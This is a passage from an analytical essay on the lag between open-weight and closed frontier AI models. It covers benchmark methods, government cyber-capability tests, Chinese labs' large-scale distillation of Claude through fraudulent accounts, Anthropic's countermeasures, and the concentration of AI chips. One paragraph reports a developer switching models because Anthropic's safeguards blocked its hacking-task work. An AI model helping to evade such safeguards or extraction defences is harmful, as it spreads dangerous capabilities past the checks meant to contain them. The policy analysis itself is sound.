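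The first evidence on that jump came on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The model was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, which would put it level with the best public models of late April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it well behind that level at hacking. On average it reached step 17 of the network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

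The sharpest difference was on ExploitBench, in which a model is given 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. An attack earns the top grade if it lets the attacker run any code they choose. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, against 32% for Kimi K3 in the joint test. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to the danger, but Epoch AI's scores also place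 GLM-5.3 close to the models of April. A capability that no open model had in July was therefore available for download by the end of September.

### Why one model can have six lags

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and enough people have tested it to show how much the results depend on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it level with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with older models, overall and on hacking, and quoted what Z.ai said about it.

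| Who measured | What they measured | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Several fields combined | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
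| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

In CAISI's two rows, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. This is also evidence against the idea that open models are further behind in hacking than in general.

#### Tests that followers train towards

Estimates of the lag differed more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. In DeepSeek's published benchmark results, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI tested it and found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

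CAISI borrowed its method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, released the day before V4, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

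Part of the disagreement may arise because developers can choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Developers can also train a model on problems like those in a well-known test, and CAISI has some evidence of this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps secret, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

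Training towards the test can't explain everything, though. V4 also did badly on CAISI's collection of hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes as public, scoring an estimated 32% against 71%. Open models may be weaker at long, difficult jobs, which older public tests seldom include. Either way, popular benchmarks probably understate the lag. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own four-month estimate, noting that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

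#### Tests that everyone passes

A test stops measuring the lag once both models get nearly everything right. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview 58 problems based on a Stanford mathematics contest, and GLM-5.2 scored higher, 97.8% to 95.0%. These school-level problems are too easy to show which model is better at mathematics, and a couple of mistakes are enough to reverse the order. On PortBench, by contrast, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

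An index that includes many such tests will make the followers look closer to the leaders, for the reason Fogelson and colleagues gave about scores with an upper limit. New tests help only briefly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The best score on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

#### The choice of skill

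Comparing models on a single benchmark can be misleading, because a follower can lead in one skill and trail badly in another. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But eWeek also reported that Mythos 5 was well ahead at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 78.0% on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54.4%, and completed 247 tasks to GLM-5.3's 130 on another test.

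Mozilla found similarly mixed results for Kimi K3. K3 ranked first in a contest where developers vote on website designs, and scored half a point below an OpenAI model on command-line tasks. On professional office work graded by experts, it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which implies, under the usual formula, that Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons. Most of these results came from the companies that sell the models.

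Tests on real work are rarer. Epoch AI gave six models 11 jobs from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model was reliable enough to replace the staff. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs like data analysis. Mantell and Stewart report that the open models struggled even with those.

#### Models that nobody outside can use

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. In Raschka's data, the first closed model to reach Ergo's score was Fable 5, in June. If Mythos Preview could already have reached that score, Ergo was closer to eight months behind than six.

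Which date to use depends on the purpose. A company choosing between products needs the date of public release. Someone measuring how long a dangerous capability stays limited to a few actors needs the date the first developer had it, which outsiders usually don't know. Followers also have private models, but that stops mattering once they publish the weights.

#### Test conditions

CAISI tested the American models' capabilities without the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests, so the lags it measured reflect what the models can do rather than what a customer can get them to do. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

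AISI also gave every model the same number of tokens, although their prices per token differ widely. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but if it succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, 70 attempts are very likely to include a success.

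None of these problems makes a lag of years likely. The largest biases probably come from private models and popular benchmarks, and both make the followers look closer than they are. For general ability, six to eight months seems a better estimate of the usual lag than three or four. Schneier on Security's claim that free models are less than a year behind is right on every measurement.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

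AISI found that the followers' lag in hacking had fallen by about a third since 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other organisations' data, found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch AI's average gap, however, widened slightly.

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one trend, because every benchmark belongs to an era. People write a test to distinguish current models, developers improve their models until nearly all pass, and everyone moves on to a new test. The researchers divide the history of language models into three successive eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. For each era, they chose the benchmarks people cared about at the time and reran most of them, using software and hardware from each open model's release date to serve it.

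On this account, the gap repeatedly widens when a leading company makes a discovery and narrows as other companies work out what it did and copy it. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

Raschka's dates fit the idea of cycles fairly well. Llama 3.1, which came late in the first era, was 71 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open reasoning model, came 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. A single average would hide this increase in the lag.

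The halving is less certain. Three eras provide only two halvings, and the result depends on which model is chosen as the start of each era. Moving the start of the agent era by a few months would change it. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader, because the leading company has usually released something better by then. Cloutier and colleagues add that benchmarks don't fully measure how useful a model is. They think hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work, despite its scores, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that Anthropic earns its money from. If they are right, the practical lag was longer than the measured lag in 2025 and has shrunk more since then.

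### The same lag can be a bigger gap

A lag in months does not describe how much better the leaders' models are. That also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the leaders' advantage is

leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(lag / doubling time)

AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that pace. The table gives the leaders' advantage at each doubling time.

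| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 8 months | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |

If the doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can do falls from 8 months to 4.7, a constant six-month lag means the leaders go from doing tasks 1.7 times as long as the followers can to doing tasks 2.4 times as long. The leaders' advantage can grow even when the lag shrinks. The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in July 2026. If the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 over the same period, the leaders' advantage rose from 2.0 to about 2.3 times.

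This account may not be quite right, because the February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024 and so partly corrects the earlier estimate instead of recording a change of speed. If ability was doubling every 4.7 months all along, the advantage fell from 3.3 to 2.3 times.

General ability does seem to be rising faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, then by about 10 more in the six months to October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 169. At the newer pace, a six-month lag equals about 10 points, compared with 7 at the rate of 14 a year. The gap still depends on who released a model last. Mozilla found a gap of only five points between the best open and closed models on 1 September, a few weeks after Kimi K3's weights came out.

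As explained in section 3, the lag in months matters more than the gap in capability where one fixed capability is enough to do harm. Where attackers and defenders compete directly, the gap matters more, because a bigger gap helps a defender with the newest closed model even if the attackers' open model is never more than six months old.

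## Who builds near-frontier models and what they owe to the leaders

Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. Premise 4 of the objection is that they would do so without the leaders' cooperation. The short lag doesn't establish this, because a developer that learns from a leader's model, or trains on chips that the leader's government controls, may keep up only while it has access to them.

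### A short list of companies

In 2023, the people who expected capable models to spread thought various groups would build them: volunteers in Sernau's memo, hobbyists in Matuschak's note, and large companies and governments in Howard's essay.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build the open OLMo models, lists 18 key open-weight models released between February 2023 and August 2026. Eight companies made all of them. Of the eight models from 2023 and 2024, Meta made four, and Mistral and DeepSeek made two each. Chinese companies made nine of the ten released since January 2025: Z.ai made four, Moonshot made two, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax made one each. OpenAI made the tenth, gpt-oss.

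This is one researcher's selection, but the rankings look similar. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026), Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 each led the open models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at different times. Alibaba announced a rival to Kimi K3 three days after K3 launched, although it is an investor in Moonshot, the company that develops Kimi.

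American companies still publish weights, including Meta with Muse Spark Open and Amazon with Ergo, released in December 2026. But at release Ergo was almost three times as far behind the leaders as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been a month earlier. Amazon owns one of the world's largest fleets of data centres, so owning chips evidently isn't enough to make a company a close follower. Mistral last appears on Lambert's list in December 2023, and by 2025 it had fallen far behind in training compute.

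Projects meant to give other countries a model of their own are either further behind the frontier or start from another developer's weights. Metabrain, from the Saudi state oil company Aramco, took about half as much compute to train as GPT-4 and about a fortieth as much as Grok-3. The makers of Thomson further trained an existing model, and Rio de Janeiro's city government built its model on one of Alibaba's. Nobody can switch off Rio's model, but most of its capabilities come from Alibaba's.

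New developers can still get near the frontier quickly, at least in China. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese companies with top benchmark scores started building language models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get near the best open models. This is good evidence that followers can do without American help, but weaker evidence that they can do without any help, because the newcomers could download DeepSeek's weights and read its papers.

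Hobbyists mostly adapt what these companies release, and the largest models are now too big for most hobbyists to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 70 chips, or 18 if compressed to half a byte each.

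### Four routes

A capability can spread from one developer to another in several ways, and a government that wants to slow that spread would have to treat each way differently.

| Route | What the follower needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Chips, engineers, data and published methods | Governments that control the sale of chips |
| Release of weights | A download, and chips to run the model | The developer or its government, before publication |
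| Distillation | Access to a stronger model, and chips to train its own | The stronger model's developer and the companies that resell access, in part |
| Theft of weights | An intruder or an insider, and chips to run the model | The developer's security staff, with help from the police and intelligence agencies |

Developers can train a model independently without permission from anyone who already has a strong one. The methods are public in a lot of detail, and nobody can withdraw what has been published. Lambert lists several families of models whose makers published their training data and code as well as the weights, and in 2022 Meta even published the logbook of the training run for its OPT model.

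Theft is the fastest route to a near-frontier model, because the thief gets the leader's own model with no lag. The 2023 leak of LLaMA was a mild case, since Meta had already shared the weights with researchers. When US officials now talk about Chinese "theft", they mean distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers.

#### Release is a decision

However cheap training becomes, a model can be downloaded only if someone publishes it. Perhaps ten companies, most of them in China, publish models near the frontier. If they all stopped, the best downloadable model would improve only as far as outsiders could improve it. The Chinese government could probably stop most of these releases with an order. The proliferation objection is therefore wrong to treat the spread of open models by this route as more or less inevitable.

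Some of the companies have started to attach conditions. Lambert's lecture compares their licences:

- Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The licence for its successor, GLM-5.3, demands a security review from companies with revenue above $10 billion.
- Moonshot requires a separate agreement from anyone whose business of running Kimi K3 for others exceeds $20 million. Meta and MiniMax have set thresholds of the same size.
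- Google went the other way. Its terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed it to restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 has a standard permissive licence.

Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before it published the weights, which suggests some concern about misuse. The revenue thresholds look more like an attempt to get paid. A licence only restrains people whom a court can reach, and criminals can ignore it. Lambert notes that many of these terms have never been tested in court. Amazon now publishes weights as well, and there is little sign so far that the companies are giving up on release.

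### How distillation works

The word originally had a narrow meaning. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to copy the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, the student's error is

error = − Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal these probabilities. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's article of February 2026, explains, an outsider sees only the text that the teacher wrote and trains on that:

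error = − log p_student(token the teacher chose)

If the teacher model picks each token according to its probabilities, the student's error against the sampled tokens averages out, over many samples, to its error against the full probabilities. A distiller can therefore make up for not seeing the probabilities by collecting many answers.

Most distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its open model Olmo 3 (CNAS, 2026). CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

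A company that distills leading models could also, in principle, overtake the companies that built them. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus.

But distillation has limits. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse, and working out which data help is itself a research problem. Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the compute, so the follower still needs a lot of chips.

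### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. They made over 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which MiniMax accounted for 13 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

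By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
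| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The newer counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total. Lambert judged that distillation is not "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies can do, but was looking at the February numbers. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable data set had 20 billion. The same assumption gives roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens for the newer counts, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train the whole of V3.

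Some of this use went beyond collecting training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, and Z.ai used it to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts or how it traced the accounts, and Anthropic competes with every company in the table.

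If the account is accurate, it weakens Lambert's point about reinforcement learning. A student model has to make its own attempts, but its developer can still depend on a leader's model to write the tasks and grade the results, without copying any of its answers. Z.ai reportedly had Claude write tasks and judge its models' outputs, and Alibaba reportedly had Claude help develop the simulated environments in which models practise.

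The most troubling case is Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3, because that model is good at hacking. According to Anthropic, Z.ai turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Its researchers had first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. So a dangerous capability that seems to have spread on its own may have come partly from a model that its developer could have guarded better.

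### The quarrel over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It was the largest open-weight model at the time and scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

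Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less impressed. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* cites a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index that places the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Allowing for the model's tendency to do better on benchmarks than in practice, Mowshowitz thought it was about as good as anyone should expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion weights. The hacking tests by the British and American governments support the same conclusion.

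On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking American rules to build its model. He alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The United States bars sales of those chips to Chinese companies.

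#### The chips

Moonshot hasn't said which chips it used to train K3. Feng reported that systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's own chips can run the model, but running a model is much easier than training one, so this is weak evidence of how Moonshot trained it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about the remedy, saying America should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it. His view doesn't dispute that Moonshot used the chips, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to as many countries as it can. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot depended on American-designed hardware for the most impressive open model of the summer, and export controls failed to keep those chips out of its hands.

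#### The distillation

The accusation about Fable is less well supported. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers criticized Kratsios for giving no justification, and some added that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. But whether distillation is theft is a legal question, and it doesn't affect whether K3 depended on distillation.

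Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

Xian's dates omit Anthropic's first release of Fable, on 9 June. The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic on 12 June, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), and the government fully lifted its controls on 30 June, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Moonshot therefore had a few days in June and two weeks in July when it could have reached Fable through resellers. That is too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but a company with a nearly finished model could collect some of Fable's answers and use them in a last round of training. The dates therefore rule out little more than K3 being mostly a copy of Fable.

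Anthropic's account is more consistent with Moonshot learning from Opus than from Fable. The company counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, but it describes the campaigns it traced as aimed at its Opus models, and the only case involving Fable seems to be Z.ai's. Anthropic published only a selection of cases, so others may have involved Fable. Mowshowitz guessed that most of the distilled material came from Fable. So far, there is decent evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude, but much less that it learned from Fable in particular.

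Mowshowitz called distillation "clearly part of the story" of K3, but nowhere near all of it. That seems about right, though it leaves open how far behind Moonshot would have been without distillation.

### Would the followers keep up alone?

Anthropic thinks Chinese developers would fall further behind if they could not distill American models. In February it argued that their rapid progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that people were wrong to take it as proof that export controls don't work. It added that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. On this view, enforcing the controls and stopping distillation would reinforce each other and together widen the gap.

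Anthropic made the argument to two US senators in a letter dated 10 June. According to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company asked for limits on China's access to advanced computing power and for clearer antitrust rules that would let American developers share information about distillation without legal risk.

Later that month Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the 2023 essay against licensing, argued that Chinese developers would probably keep up even if American companies shut them out. Kapoor gave five reasons, some stronger than others.

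One argument is that defences already existed and had not worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiding their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic was refusing Chinese customers, yet the gap between open and closed models hadn't grown. Anthropic's September figures undermine this argument because they show that Chinese companies were still making millions of exchanges a day with its models over the same months. Nobody has yet seen how the gap would change if the defences kept those companies out.

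Kapoor also thinks that American observers give Chinese developers too little credit for real improvements in how they train models, and that cutting off distillation might push them to innovate more. Lambert agrees that they are skilled and calls their reinforcement learning systems excellent. Nobody knows how much faster they would innovate if that happened.

The third reason is an analogy with the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one showed it was possible. DeepSeek followed OpenAI into reasoning models in this way, and Z.ai followed the leaders into coding agents. I find this convincing as an account of how followers catch up, but it's a strange argument for their independence, because they need somebody else to show what works. If regulation slowed the leaders down, the followers would have less to imitate and would probably slow down too, whereas the objection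 depends on their carrying on as before.

Kapoor's fourth point is that many improvements don't need a large training run. People can train an existing model a little further, let it reason for longer, or give it better scaffolding, which is the software around a model that supplies tools and keeps track of a long task. These methods can narrow the gap in what users get out of the models even if the gap between the models themselves widens. But the leaders can use the same methods, so better scaffolding doesn't obviously help a follower catch up, although it does help an attacker reach a fixed level of danger.

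Kapoor gives the most weight to the lack of any secret technique. Developers understand the main methods for training a frontier model, and outsiders can work out what the leading companies plan to do next from the jobs that they and their suppliers advertise. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, compute explained most of the best models' performance, which supports Kapoor's view. But if compute explains that much, a follower that knows every method but has too few chips will still be behind, so Kapoor's best argument against relying on secrecy is also a decent argument for the export controls Anthropic supports.

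Lambert takes a position somewhere in between, with an argument that connects the two halves of Anthropic's case. A company that can't buy enough chips can buy answers computed on somebody else's, so distillation is "a shortcut to more compute", and chip shortages make it more attractive. Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation while the leading companies sell access to their models through so many channels, and expects restrictions on chips to achieve far more. A leading company could offer its best model only within its own products, but Lambert thinks none will risk giving up that much business.

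### What would settle it

A large and lasting cut in extraction should make models trained after it lag further behind the frontier if Anthropic is right, but leave the lag about the same if Kapoor is right. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier since 2023 at roughly seven months.

A fair test would need to cut off access to all the leading American models, because distillers can switch between them. The followers' supply of chips would have to stay on roughly the same trend, or nobody could tell which restriction had caused the result. The comparison should also use private tests, since popular benchmarks overstate the followers' abilities.

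It would take patience as well. The five lags at release in section 5 have a standard deviation of about 46 days. To compare them with the next five models, a rough rule is that the average has to move by at least

2 × 46 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 58 days

before the change stands out from ordinary variation. A loss of one month would be invisible for years.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reported early evidence that the amount of data distillers harvest had fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. These are the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and distillers want them more than the answers.

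According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has limited what new accounts can do with a model's earlier reasoning, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and started charging for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. In Anthropic's experiment, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for a model trained on summaries of that reasoning.

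That experiment suggests that a distiller who can get only summaries loses a fair amount on one benchmark, but far from everything. Even a 90% cut in exchanges may leave a distiller with plenty. A tenth of the 190 million exchanges would be 19 million, more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic's researchers found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

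The cut also applies to only one company's models. Z.ai has already shown how easily a distiller can switch to less guarded models, which is why Anthropic urged other developers to adopt similar defences. They may be slow to do so because distillers are paying customers. Xu reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic.

The October safeguards reduced an input, but nobody has shown an effect on the lag, so the deciding observation is still missing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, is the only Chinese model in Raschka's table released since then, and it seems to favour Kapoor. It had the shortest lag of the five, and the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, was one of the first with the new protections. But Moonshot could have collected its training data before those protections arrived, or taken it from another company's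 model. A developer that began collecting only in September would be unlikely to have a large new model ready before 2027.

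## What the concentration of computing power implies

A follower needs chips to get a near-frontier model by any route, if only to run it. Premise 5 of the objection is that no scarce input remains that a state could control. In support of this premise, Koonin pointed out that AI chips are on open sale, but a few companies buy most of them.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who holds the world's AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts each chip by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second by the number an H100 can do. This ignores memory and software, so it is a rough guide to how useful a chip is in practice. By the end of 2025, chip makers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures for other owners and for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined come from subtraction.

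| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 850,000 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases and Chinese-made chips | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 3% |
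| Everyone else | 2.7 million | 14% |

The first three rows cover the five hyperscalers. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, while the Chinese share has fallen. Google leads because of the TPU, a chip it designs for itself, which accounts for almost 4 million of its 5 million.

None of these companies publishes a full inventory. Nvidia tells investors that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among those customers using financial analysts' estimates, checks the result against what each company spends on equipment, and adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. This method can produce errors. Epoch AI (2026) found in April that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. Epoch AI also has no full breakdown of "everyone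 else", which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies.

The trend towards concentration may be slowing. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The stock of chips has also changed a great deal since the table's date. New capacity doubles about every nine months, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chipmakers combined had sold by the end of 2025. It also found that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

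OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, mostly from the hyperscalers. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million. Because chips take a few months to install, Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 16 million were running at the time. The five developers were therefore using a little under 40% of them.

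Meta and Google use some of the other 10 million to choose which advertisements and posts their users see. The rest serve cloud customers and smaller developers. This division may not last, because OpenAI's computing power was quadrupling each year while the world's was tripling. If those rates held and Anthropic grew as fast as OpenAI, a combined share of 20% for the two companies would grow to 40% in about two and a half years.

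### The supply chain

Even fewer companies design and manufacture the chips. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips, and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. All three companies design their own chips but rely on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture the processors. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

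An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory. The manufacturer then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on another piece of silicon, which connects them through thousands of tiny wires.

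A government that wants to restrict AI chips can therefore focus on a few companies, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. Washington has done this to China since October 2022, when it restricted advanced chips, and has tightened the rules several times since. Koonin is right that anyone can rent a small number of chips without attracting attention. Whether that supports the objection depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs.

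### How many chips a large run takes

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have commonly used for training. Suppose that a developer gets 40% of that in practice and trains for 90 days, about as long as GPT-4 took. Each chip then contributes

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing the size of a training run by this number gives the number of chips it needs. The last column assumes each chip rents for $2 an hour, the price Epoch AI uses for H100s in one of its checks. It covers only the final run.

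| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of a stock of 1 million | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | 6,400 | 0.6% | $28 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 3% | $140 million |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 160,000 | 16% | $700 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 32% | $1.4 billion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 million | 320% | $14 billion |

The official Chinese stock at the end of 2025 was roughly a million H100-equivalents. That is plenty for models on the scale of 2025, so the concentration of computing power can't keep those models from China. It can't keep them from many other buyers either, because the 10 million running chips that the leading developers weren't using would have been enough for about 300 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

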